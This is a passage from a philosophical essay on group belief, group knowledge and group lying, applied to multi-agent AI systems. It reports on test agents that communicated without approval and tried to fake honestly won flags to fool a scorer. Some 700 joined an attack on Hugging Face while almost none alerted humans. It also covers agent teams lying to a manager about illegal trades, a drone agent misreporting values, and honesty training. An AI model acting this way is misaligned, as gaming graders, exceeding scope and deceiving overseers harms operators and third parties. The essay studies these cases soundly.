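Every member believed that East Town was best, so on summative accounts the group believed this too. Gilbert's account gives the same result if the leaders agreed to let the choice stand as their view. The private facts did not affect the decision, so a functionalist has no reason to say that the group believed North Hill was best. If knowledge requires belief, the group knew that North Hill was best only in the weak sense that the information was somewhere among its members.

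A stronger claim would require showing that the private facts normally guide what the group does. One test, as with a record in a shared memory, is to change a fact and see whether the answer changes. If the dam were not about to release water, the bridge to West City would stay open, and a group that uses its information should usually take that into account. A wrong vote for East Town may be just a lapse if the group gets such questions right 80 per cent of the time, but it is the normal result if the group is right only 3.7 per cent of the time.

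Rebutting the claim requires showing that the facts never came together, or that the group would have voted the same way whatever the facts were. The transcript can show whether the agents shared the facts. If nobody mentioned the dam, the group failed to communicate. If all four facts came up and the agents still chose East Town, each agent had everything it needed in its own context and failed to reason from it. There is then a stronger case that the group knew, but the group still didn't believe the right answer.

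One member's knowledge isn't enough for the group to know something either. In the deceptive turnip story, Hannah knows throughout where the turnip is, but she tries to stop the others from finding out. Her knowledge could count as the group's if she were its only operative member on the question, but not when the group decides by majority.

It is easier to show that a group should have known something than that it did know. If an operator could have raised accuracy from 3.7 to 80 per cent by having agents exchange facts before voting, saying that no agent had worked out the answer is a poor excuse.

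These percentages don't show how often deployed systems fail, because the tasks are short, each has one right answer, and in HiddenBench the shared facts are misleading by design. At a real firm, shared facts are often good evidence, and agents may be able to look things up or ask a person. But real work can also be harder. In the evacuation task, each agent has one private fact, which it can easily put in its first message, whereas an agent with ten thousand records has to choose which to mention, often without knowing what the other agents need.

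## What the agents' message board believed in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged information on a message board the company had not approved. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and prove it by retrieving a piece of data known as a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents wrote and how they reasoned. The episode is a useful test of group belief, although nobody designed it as one, because the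 agents decided for themselves what to share and whom to trust.

The evidence has limits. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days on site at OpenAI. They agreed with the company on dates and seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had investigated it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the three say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

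Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in full, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all the others on an internal research model. The analysing agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents in the attack look more coordinated than they were. Many of those agents also wrote about themselves as a "collective", so an uncritical reader could easily conclude that there was a single believer.

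### A check that did not exist

Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the board believed the scorer would read each agent's transcript, see how it had obtained the flag and fail it for cheating. As the researchers understand it, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have got perfect scores just by submitting the flags.

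The agents looked for ways to make a flag seem honestly won. Most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face was devoted to this, and the attack had much the same purpose. According to the analysis, 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour wanted information about the scorer or access to it, although Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully. The agents called any agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag. One poisoned agent had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early for an experiment, partly because it thought its chances were already close to zero.

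The agents believed that the scorer would read the transcripts. This belief was false, so it wasn't knowledge, but it was reasonable. According to the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method, and the agents inferred the rest from the published paper on ExploitGym.

Many individual agents clearly believed it, so the group can count as believing it too on a summative account. Their grounds were compatible, as Lackey's account requires, because they relied on the same paper. But their agreement was poor evidence that the belief was true, since nearly all the agents in the attack were copies of one model.

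It is less clear whether the agents jointly accepted the claim, which Gilbert's account requires. They did hold each other to commitments. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and that the result could help hundreds of others. This looks like the standing to rebuke that Gilbert describes, but the commitment was to run an experiment, not to uphold a claim. If an agent had doubted that the scorer would read transcripts, it would have disagreed with the others without breaking a promise to them.

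The functional account fits better. The claim passes three parts of the four-question test for a shared memory. It came from evidence, agents passed it on when it was relevant, and it determined what hundreds of them worked on. It is harder to say whether the claim would have changed with the evidence, the fourth part, because the agents never obtained evidence that refuted it.

A belief of the board probably explains nothing beyond what the agents' own beliefs explain. The best reason to think it does explain more is that the agents delegated work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received assignments that originated with a single coordinator, sometimes through other agents. An agent several steps down could work on a small part of a plan that made sense only if the scorer read transcripts, without ever considering whether the scorer read them. The board's belief that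 the scorer would read transcripts would then explain why the task existed, but so would the coordinator's belief. And nearly all the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour were interested in the scorer themselves, so few of them seem to have been working without the belief.

An operator could help settle this by posting convincing evidence, on a copy of the system, that no such check existed. If the agents stopped trying to disguise their flags, the board was probably sustaining the belief. If each agent went back to the paper and kept trying to disguise its flags, the agents held the belief independently, and the board had mainly helped them act on it.

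The agents' behaviour also shows in more detail what they believed. They wanted to alter the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering the record of their reasoning, even though a scorer that read everything would have seen them discussing how to cheat. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. Perhaps the agents expected the scorer to read only their actions, or perhaps they never drew this fairly obvious consequence from their belief, in which case they lacked one of the usual marks of belief.

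### Notes for a successor

The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. About ten hours later, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and asked for its notes. The first agent sent them and explained that the board could already produce flags, but that the scorer would be strict about where they came from. The new agent saw from the notes that the first had already inspected one piece of code, and decided that it didn't need to inspect it again. It then coordinated hundreds of other agents, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

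The handover resembles one person telling another what they have found out. The first agent believed what it wrote, and the second came to believe it by reading it. The first agent was also still running later that day, so at least one agent believed the findings throughout. The two agents' beliefs explain the handover, and attributing a belief to the board as well adds nothing to the explanation.

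The handover supports treating each context as a separate believer when counting members, at least for what agents learn while they work. The newcomer had the same task as the first agent and introduced itself as an exact duplicate, but it still needed the notes and chose a name to distinguish itself from the first agent.

The case also shows how a mistake can outlast the agent that made it. The notes contained real results and the false claim about the scorer, and the successor based its assignments on both. The successor might have got the same idea from the paper, but an agent that inherits a conclusion has less reason to work it out again.

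### Messages from agents that had stopped

Agents could not normally learn anything about how the scorer treated them, because submitting an answer ended their run. One agent realised that, before submitting, an agent could arrange for an automatic message to reach the board once scoring began. The agent would never see the message, and a fault in the arrangement could make the agent fail its task. Several agents tried it anyway, and one described doing so as altruistic. Some of the early messages were false alarms, and the agents apologised for them. A later attempt, with help from a dozen or more other agents, revealed a small detail of how the scorer ran, which others used to plan further attempts.

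Of the four findings, this is the most promising candidate for a belief held by the board. The agent that arranged the message could not know what it would contain, because the agent stopped running before there was anything to report. Until another agent read the message, the group did not have even distributed knowledge of its contents, meaning that the agents could not have worked them out by pooling everything they knew.

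A functionalist could say that the group believed the message as soon as it arrived, provided agents were watching for such messages and ready to act on them. That seems fair, but it adds little to an explanation of what the agents did. Once an agent had read the message, its own belief explained what it did next, and the sender only had to believe that others would read it. Wijk and colleagues point out that some of these experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone. That makes the discovery a collective achievement, but it doesn't require a collective believer, just as two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone while each acts on their own beliefs.

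In other cases, information may have gone longer without any agent believing it. Sometimes an agent's working environment crashed and returned to an earlier state. The agent lost its memory of whatever it had done since that state, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. It could relearn from them what it had once known, as someone with amnesia might from their own diary.

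OpenAI's own technical report on the incident describes a similar event on 19 July. Agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found material that the earlier agents left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to an internal service. If all the earlier agents had stopped by then, the information had survived without any agent that believed it. But nobody had arranged for new agents to look there, so until some did, the information was more like a book in a library than a belief ready to guide action.

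### The theory about resets

The agents called these returns to an earlier state "resets" and wanted to know what caused them. On the morning of 9 July, one agent reported a reset and asked whether others had seen one too. Another agent tried to cause one deliberately and promised to report back, but never posted again. Within about ten minutes, others had concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to try it again.

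Agents then began to report resets that nobody had tried to cause. An early theory was that these resets happened when an agent ran out of computer memory. As more resets occurred, many agents reported that they had been using little memory at the time, and the theory lost support. The agents decided that they needed more data, and some set up automatic logs of when resets happened.

This is how a belief should respond to evidence, and the board made the response possible. An agent that had reset once, while using a lot of memory, had no reason from its own experience to doubt the theory. It could learn of the counterexamples only because other agents had posted them on the board. But the change still seems to have happened one agent at a time, as each read the reports and revised its own view. "The board dropped the theory" summarizes this well, leaving out only which agents changed their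 minds and when.

The theory about resets and the belief about the scorer fared differently, but not necessarily because the agents were more open-minded about resets. A reset gave them new evidence whether they wanted it or not. The obvious way to test the belief about the scorer was to submit a flag and see whether it passed, but an agent that did so stopped running before it could learn the result. A group that is willing to change its mind can still keep a false belief for days if its members can't get the evidence against it.

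The agents also sometimes handled evidence about resets poorly. One used very little data to predict when the next wave would come, and others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. Another noticed the interval between two large waves, expected a third after a similar interval, and persuaded other agents to speed up their plans. The third wave came much later than predicted.

Agents could evidently hold different beliefs about resets at the same time, which is one reason not to think of the board as a single believer. They also disagreed about what to do. An agent could ask the others to hold off on an action or veto a proposal, and the others often complied. But some agents ignored these requests and vetoes, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. The phrase "the board believed" works well for beliefs about the scorer, on which the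 agents largely agreed. On questions that divided them, it is safer to say which agents believed what.

### What the agents knew about the attack

Each agent could see without pooling information that attacking Hugging Face was not part of its task. Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often said so in their reasoning. They found none that had concluded the attack was permitted. One agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

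When the attack began, 533 agents were already established on the board, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. A few held back. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but first asked the board for consent. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the second agent dropped the idea.

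A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans to what was happening, and none did. According to the analysis, some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to report and did not look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

If the samples are representative, summative accounts imply that the group knew the attack was out of scope. A functionalist might hesitate to agree, because this knowledge so rarely changed what the agents did. But people often knowingly break rules, and their knowledge may still show in what they say and in the few things they refuse to do. The vetoed email is evidence of such knowledge. Many of these agents individually had the relevant knowledge, unlike the members of groups in the hidden-profile experiments, so a better shared memory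 would not have stopped the attack.

### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI acknowledges in its report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It doesn't specify which signals, but it describes three occasions before the attack when its staff noticed something wrong.

| Date | What staff noticed | Who noticed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent was using a message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI describes no response |
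| 27 June | Suspicious network activity came from an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board | Responders investigating a security alert | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5–6 July | Someone had gained administrator-level control of an internal service that the agents used | Incident responders | They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |

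OpenAI adds that, at the time of the July repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or why communication between agents mattered. The agents started a new board on 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

Whether OpenAI knew depends on which fact is in question. It almost certainly did not know during the attack that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company learned of the breach only about a week later. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A company that believed its own agents were responsible would be unlikely to start by asking that. Staff began investigating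 after an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July they found evidence connecting the agents to the attack.

OpenAI could not have learned of the attack from the early signals, because the attack had not happened yet, whereas the parts supplier had the whole answer on file. Once the attack began, OpenAI's systems held a detailed record of it in the agents' transcripts and on the board. But no person at the company seems to have read that record in time, and an unread record is not enough for knowledge. About 700 agents knew about the attack because they were taking part in it. Counting their knowledge as OpenAI's would need a further argument, since the company was testing them and nobody had asked them to report on one another.

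There is a better case that OpenAI knew by 27 June that agents were using an unapproved message board, because the responders had found it and connected it to a particular test. If the staff who advised on whether to stop the test were operative members on that question and knew what the responders had found, Lackey's account implies that the company knew about the board, even though some of its leaders did not. On a functional account, the answer is less clear. The information reached the people deciding about one test, but it does not seem to have influenced the decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI may have known about the board for the purpose of handling an alert but not for deciding which tests were safe to run.

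It is easier to argue that OpenAI should have recognised the danger. Between them, its staff had learned that agents were communicating without permission, that some had reached the internet and that someone had taken control of a service the agents used. Together these facts were a strong reason to be cautious about restarting the tests, though they did not show that an attack on another company would follow. They are also much easier to interpret in hindsight.

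Better communication might not have been enough, however. The responders in June already knew about the board and which test it came from, and staff still saw no need to stop that test, so part of the failure was poor judgement. OpenAI's planned changes address both problems. It intends to list the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and to clarify who can pause a test. It also expects teams that receive a serious alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

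OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If so, the company could have known in time by using tools it had working within weeks of the attack. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not extend to checking this estimate or OpenAI's other claims. The account of who knew what, and when, also comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the answer. Courts have their own ways of deciding what a company knew and can demand documents and testimony that outside researchers did not have.

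## When a group of agents lies

Many of the agents on the July 2026 message board wanted the scorer to think they had won their flags honestly. If several of them had agreed on a false story about a flag and submitted it, most people would say they had lied, and probably that the group had too. Ball's *Critical Notice* describes two examples from Lackey's book of how companies respond to the same accusation. Volkswagen blamed certain individuals, not the company, for its false emissions claims. National Semiconductor, in a case from 1984, accepted responsibility as a company but would not blame any particular person. Lackey thinks both answers are inadequate, because a group can be responsible for a lie and its responsibility depends on what its members did.

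### Lies, mistakes and indifference

On Lackey's definition, a group lies to someone if and only if it states a claim to them, believes the claim is false, and intends to deceive them about it by stating it. She defines deceiving as actively concealing information about whether the claim is true. A firm that merely declines to discuss its test results is withholding information, which does not count as deceiving in this sense.

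Suppose the parts supplier tells a customer that batch 40 is safe at 90 °C. If the supplier believes this and the batch is unsafe, it has made a mistake. If it believes the batch is unsafe and wants the customer to think otherwise, it has lied. If it doesn't care whether the batch is safe and says whatever will close the sale, the statement is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense. Dunn quotes Frankfurt's description of the bullshitter as "neither on the side of the true nor on the side of the false".

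A lying firm and an indifferent one would both say "safe" whatever the test had found, so the answer alone won't distinguish them. But a firm that lies about a test result will often also hide the result or prepare for questions about it, while an indifferent firm may never have looked at it.

Ball objects that Lackey's definition counts some true statements as lies. Imagine an agent that misreads a valve's 180 °C limit as 80 °C, then tries to mislead a customer by saying the valve is safe at 90 °C. On Lackey's definition, the agent has lied. Ball would say it tried to lie and failed, because a lie has to be false. He accepts that such a speaker can still be dishonest, so the disagreement is mostly about what to call a lie. But a researcher who counts only false statements will miss agents that try to deceive and happen to say something true.

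### The tobacco company argument

Lackey holds that any account of group belief must distinguish a group's sincere assertions from clear cases of lying. According to Dunn, she calls this requirement, and a parallel one about bullshit, "non-negotiable". She thinks joint acceptance accounts fail to meet it, and her main example is the tobacco company Philip Morris.

Suppose a company's directors, like those in Lackey's argument from direction of fit, jointly accept that smoking is safe while knowing that it is harmful, and the company tells the public that smoking is safe. On Gilbert's account, the company believes what it says, so its statement can't be a lie. But the statement plainly is a lie, so Lackey concludes that the account is wrong.

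*Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (Schwengerer 2022) argues that her cases are not decisive. One way to resist them is to distinguish accepting a claim from agreeing to state it. Directors who agree to tell the public that smoking is safe have not necessarily agreed to let that stand as their view. If one director proposed at the next meeting that the company stop saving for lawsuits because smoking is safe, the others would remind her that this was only the public line. This answer works for a company that is frank in private, but not for a board that keeps up the pretence in its own meetings.

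In a 2020 online discussion hosted by the Mind Association and Aristotelian Society, Bill Wringe suggested another repair, which is to count joint acceptance as belief unless the group's behaviour makes most sense if it believes the opposite. He pointed out that a company convinced that smoking was safe would have had little reason to look for evidence that would confuse the issue or to lobby the American Medical Association, as Philip Morris did. Lackey replied that really good liars behave exactly as believers would, and that believers don't always act on their beliefs. She believes that scuba diving is safe and lets her daughter take lessons, but is sometimes too frightened to dive herself.

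Lackey's reply is right about what an observer would see, but a liar and a believer would still act differently if circumstances changed. A company that knows smoking is dangerous acts as if it were safe because other people are watching, and would act differently in secret. A functional account can include this difference. Ball also notes that an account on which groups can believe things their members don't could, in principle, meet Lackey's demand. The tobacco case is therefore a good objection to simple joint acceptance, but it doesn't show that a group's beliefs must be those of its members.

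Lackey's own account also has trouble with the demand. It implies that the board in pluralistic ignorance, whose directors secretly thought smoking was safe, was sincere when it publicly denied the dangers, even though the directors had planned the denial as a lie. *On group lies and lying to oneself* argues more broadly that her view may let groups escape the charge of lying, though she set out to hold them accountable.

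### Bright's reply

Liam Kofi Bright, who took part in the same discussion, treats concepts such as group belief as tools that should help regulators and the public get institutions to reason and behave better. He doubts that the distinction between sincere and insincere statements is the most useful one for that purpose.

In Bright's example, a company has set up its way of forming views so that it produces bad results whether or not anyone believes them. Anansi, a trickster from West African folklore, then makes the company sincerely believe those results. Its statements are no longer lies, but its way of forming views is as bad as before, and Bright thinks critics should focus on that.

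Kian Mintz-Woo objected that beliefs often matter even when the outcome is the same, since people don't usually hold someone liable for doing what that person had reason to think was right. Bright answered that he wants concepts that lead people to do what is actually right, so what seemed right to them is secondary. He doesn't deny that lying is bad.

Bright is right that sincerity is a poor defence for a company with a process like that. But the distinction between lies and mistakes is useful even for his purposes. If a company has made an honest mistake, a regulator can send it the missing evidence and expect it to correct its statement. A company that lied already has the evidence, so the regulator will need penalties or an independent check. Regulators need a concept that identifies lying groups. It matters less whether that concept is group belief. A pluralist could use one sense of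 "belief" to identify lies and another to judge how well a group forms its views.

### Agents that agree on a cover story

A system of agents can come to state a falsehood in at least three ways:

- **A shared cover story:** all the agents know the truth and agree to say something else.
- **A misled speaker:** one agent knows the truth and gives false information to another, which repeats it in good faith.
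- **An unread record:** no agent knows the truth, but the system's records contradict what it says.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found examples of shared cover stories in a simulated investment firm run by three agents. Maya gathers information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena decides whether to trade and reports to a manager called Amy. The public advice on one company, Linear Group, is to hold its shares. But Sally, an insider, has revealed that the company is about to announce a merger, so buying the shares would be very profitable but illegal. If the team buys, it has to explain why, and Amy then asks whether it knew about the merger in advance. For comparison, a single agent did all three jobs.

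The researchers used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. They combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times per model with single agents and 100 times with teams, for a total of 14,000 runs each.

| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among runs with a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
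| Kept up the deception when asked, among runs that hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all of these, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager twice as often as single agents did, almost entirely because they made the illegal trade more often. If they had made it as often as single agents, about 32 per cent of their runs would have ended in a sustained deception, hardly more than for one agent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that teams are more willing to do something they will want to hide than that they are more willing to lie about it afterwards.

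The gap between teams and single agents was widest when the firm faced closure and the agents might be replaced or deleted. Under this pressure, 87 per cent of team runs ended in sustained deception, against 36 per cent for single agents. With ethical instructions, which forbade insider trading, the figures under the same pressure were 80 and 9 per cent. The "ruthless" instructions told agents to cheat, lie and break laws, so deception in those runs is less surprising.

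In some runs, the agents discussed what to tell Amy before they answered her. In one, a team running on Google's Gemma-3-27B agreed to deny everything, and Noah and Elena then each told her they had known nothing about the merger. Another team agreed to say it had traded only after the announcement. These are selected examples, and the rates in the table are for deceptive answers, not private agreements. An automated judge classified the runs, and a person who checked 700 of them agreed with it every time.

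The Gemma team's denial is a group lie on Lackey's definition, because all the agents knew about the tip and denied it in order to deceive. It can also count as a lie on Gilbert's account, because the agents agreed only on what to say. One of them wrote privately that "outright lying is unavoidable here", so they had not let the denial stand as their view. But if they had written only "We based this trade on public information. Agreed?" and then kept to that among themselves, they might count as believing it on Gilbert's account. Lackey's objection applies again and seems right here, because whether the team lied would depend on how the agents worded their agreement, even though they would have known the same facts and misled Amy in the same way.

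#### Training agents to be honest

Onyame and colleagues also tried to reduce the deception with a training method they call PACT. They first trained the smaller model in each family on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier lie. None of the examples involved insider trading. They trained the larger models on the same examples, then had each one write its own answers to about 9,800 further prompts. At every step of an answer, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each possible next token, a word or part of a word. Training reduced the difference

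Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p(v) is the larger model's probability for token v, q(v) is the honest smaller model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The penalty is high when the larger model favours a token that the smaller one thinks unlikely. Since the larger model writes the answers itself, it gets correction in the situations that its own habits lead to.

Across all conditions, sustained deception by teams fell from 62 to 30 per cent after the honesty examples alone, and to 15 per cent with the full method. Under the threat of closure, it fell from 80 to 3 per cent in teams with ethical instructions, but only from 87 to 37 per cent in teams with ruthless instructions.

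Much of the improvement came from teams no longer making the trade. In the ethical case, the share of teams that traded fell from 91 to 6 per cent. When the instructions were to maximise profit under the same threat, 62 per cent still traded after training, and more than half of those teams deceived Amy when she asked, down from about 94 per cent. But the training did change some teams' answers. One team made the trade, privately rejected a denial as dishonest, and told Amy it had known about the merger.

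### An agent that misleads its partner

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would mislead a partner that depended on it. Two agents controlled simulated drones exploring a grid, where each cell was worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinating agent sent the first drone a list of cells with their true values. The first drone passed the list to the second, which had no other source of information. The second drone chose a cell, and then the first chose from the rest. Both were to maximise the team's score first and their own score second.

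Over eight runs of four rounds each, the first drone reported 128 values, of which 72, or 56 per cent, were false. It gave false values in every run. Most often it reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In the opening round of one run, it reported a cell worth 1 as a 2 and a cell worth 2 as a 0. The second drone took the cell reported as a 2, and the first kept the cell that was worth 2. The first drone finished that run with 8 points and the second with 4.

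The team's score in that opening round would have been 3 whichever drone took the better cell, so the false report changed only who got the points. The first drone had a reason to report false values, because its instructions told it to care about its own score whenever the team's score was not at stake. False values alone don't prove an intention to deceive, since a model can also miscopy numbers, but random errors would be unlikely to leave the drone with the best cell in all four rounds. A message's meaning can also change gradually as agents pass it on, without any agent trying to mislead another, and Huang and colleagues treat this as a separate failure.

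In this experiment one agent misled another, and nobody outside the system heard the false values. If the second drone had reported them to a customer, it would have been sincere, but the group might still have lied. Ball reports Lackey's view that a group can assert something through a spokesperson who is not a member, such as a lawyer. If a company's safety director gives its lawyer false test results to present, the company can lie through the lawyer even if the lawyer believes the results.

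Whether the drones' group lied would depend on the first drone's role. If its output determines what the system says about cell values, it is the operative member on that question, and on Lackey's account the group believes whatever that drone believes. If the coordinating agent normally checks the values and the first drone has bypassed the check, it is more natural to say that one agent deceived the group. In either case, investigators who examined only the speaker would find nothing wrong. The operator could have prevented the deception in the experiment by letting the coordinating agent send both drones the true values, which it knew.

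### Records that nobody read

The parts supplier's false answer about batch 40 involved unread records, and the fault could be a lie, recklessness or a failure to check.

The case for calling it a lie is weak. On every account considered so far, the firm did not believe that the batch was unsafe. One could argue that it did by drawing on Ball's example of an organisation with a written policy for some rare event. The policy's author has left, and no current member has read it. Ball thinks that the organisation may already believe what is written in the policy, because the policy is poised to guide its actions. But in his example the members consult the policy when the event occurs. The supplier's records were not poised to guide anything, since the sales agent never opened them. Even if the firm did have the belief, nobody intended to deceive the customer.

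A definition of deception can leave out intention and still depend on what the signaller believes. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that differs from the signaller's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action does or could benefit the signaller. The customer acted reasonably, and the firm gained a sale. But the case doesn't meet this definition, because the customer's belief didn't differ from the sales agent's, if the agent had one, or from anything else the firm believed. Chen and colleagues also describe deception more loosely, as systematically producing false beliefs in a way that benefits the sender. By that standard, a sales agent that always said "safe" would be deceptive even if it had never looked at a test result.

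Recklessness means taking a known risk without a good reason. The sales agent was reckless if it noticed that it had no information about the batch and said "safe" anyway, which would also make its answer bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. If the firm keeps a log of the agent's reasoning, the log might show this. The people who run the system can be reckless even when no agent is. If they read ten complaints about unchecked safety answers and changed nothing, they knew that another wrong answer was likely.

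The example as it stands includes no such warnings, and the firm is best described as having broken a duty to check. A flat statement that a batch is safe invites the customer to rely on it and suggests that the speaker has some basis for it. Checking would have taken two searches of the firm's own store, and a mistake could injure someone.

*Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* (Hormio 2022) proposes that an honest group statement should not conflict with what the group knows about the matter, or with the beliefs of the relevant operative subgroups, unless there is a coherent reason for the conflict. The supplier would have such a reason if, for example, it had found that its test equipment was faulty. The valve case shows that the principle has to cover beliefs taken together. "Batch 40 is safe at 90 °C" contradicts the combination of what the testing agent believed about valve V and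 what the ordering agent believed about the batch, but it contradicts neither belief alone. Read this way, the principle implies that the firm's statement fell short of honesty even though it wasn't a lie.

### What honesty could require of a system

People usually count as honest if they say what they believe. That standard is too weak for a system in which the agent that speaks for the group may have read almost none of the information the system holds. Its designers could add three requirements.

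The system should search its records before it makes an assertion, and how thoroughly depends on what could go wrong. A question about opening hours may need no search, while a question about safe temperatures should lead to a search for the batch and then for each part in it. An agent can't always tell which questions are dangerous, so it may be better for the operator to require a search for whole classes of questions than to let the agent decide.

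The system should also tell people how much it searched. "Our order record shows valve V, and our only test of that valve found that it fails above 80 °C" lets a customer judge the answer and ask about later tests. "I haven't checked our test results" is less helpful but still honest. A standard warning that answers may contain errors isn't enough, because it is the same whether the system searched everything or nothing. The description must also come from a log of the search, since an agent that hasn't searched can easily write that it has.

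Finally, the system should correct earlier statements when it learns that they were wrong. Lackey's distinction between rogue and bad spokespersons, which Ball describes, explains why. A rogue spokesperson speaks for a firm without authority, so the firm hasn't made the statement and can disown it. A bad spokesperson has authority but says something the firm disagrees with, so the firm has made the statement and has to retract it. The supplier gave its sales agent the job of answering customers, so it can't disown the agent's answer about batch 40, even if the instance that gave it has since shut down.

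To correct its answers later, the firm has to keep a list of what it told each customer and which records each answer relied on. When the testing agent files a new result for valve V, the system can find every answer that depended on the old one. An answer based on no record won't turn up in that search, so the system also needs to list its unsupported answers and check them when relevant information arrives.

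These requirements would have helped the parts supplier's customer, but they would not have stopped the trading team, which had all the relevant facts and decided to hide them. An operator who suspects a cover story needs to read the agents' private messages or compare their answers with an independent record of what they did. Seeing the original record as well as another agent's report of it helps a speaker that has been misled.

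### Testing agents one at a time

Checking whether each agent says what it believes is a natural way to test a system for honesty, but it can miss dangerous answers. If an examiner questioned the parts supplier's agents privately, the testing and ordering agents would repeat what they had recorded, and the sales agent would say that the batch is safe. If each gave the same answer to customers and colleagues, all three would pass. The examiner would conclude that the system was honest, even though the sales agent would give the next customer the same dangerous answer.

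This is close to Bright's example, except that it doesn't need a trickster. The sales agent may sincerely believe the result of a bad process, and testing its sincerity can't show that the process was bad.

An operator has to test the system as a whole to find the fault. They could give one agent a made-up fact about a valve and another a made-up fact about a batch, then ask the sales agent a question that depends on both. They could then change one fact and ask again. Suppose the system contradicts its own records on 120 of 200 such questions, while every agent sincerely reports what it believes. The agents would score 100 per cent for sincerity even though the system gave a wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

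Testing only the speaker's sincerity could even make things worse. An agent that calls a dangerous product safe can fail the sincerity test if it knows about the danger, but can pass if it has never seen the product's safety test results. A firm could therefore improve its score by keeping its sales agent away from those results.

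## How courts decide what a company knows

Many legal wrongs require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as knowledge or intent, so courts need rules for deciding when a company has one. For example, a company that keeps its test results from its sales staff can truthfully say that the salesperson who called a product safe didn't know it was dangerous. Courts have to decide whether the salesperson's ignorance is a defence for the company.

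### Imputation from one employee

The basic rule is imputation, by which the law treats one party's knowledge as another's. In the United States, a company is responsible for what its employees do and know within the scope of their jobs, provided they act at least partly for its benefit. Lawyers call this respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", and the Supreme Court applied it to crimes in a 1909 case against a railway company. If a warehouse manager knowingly buys stolen valves because they are cheap and his firm needs them, the law treats the firm as having knowingly bought stolen goods, even if its directors would have fired him for it.

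The rule doesn't cover employees who act only for themselves. Judge Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.*, imagines an employee who embezzles tens of millions of dollars and hides the theft, which causes his company to overstate its assets. The employee knows the published figures are wrong, but the company isn't guilty of fraud, because he wasn't trying to help it.

One clerk's knowledge can be enough for imputation, whereas summative accounts of group belief require more people. But the clerk must have all the knowledge that the offence requires. Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, describe a case in which nobody does. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest involving a contractor. Employee B knows about a conflict but not about the certificate.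 The company has therefore made a false statement without either employee knowingly making one.

Some US courts apply the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know.

### The Bank of New England case

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough withdrew more than that from one branch of the Bank of New England 31 times. Each time, he gave a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and the teller handed him the total in a lump sum. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

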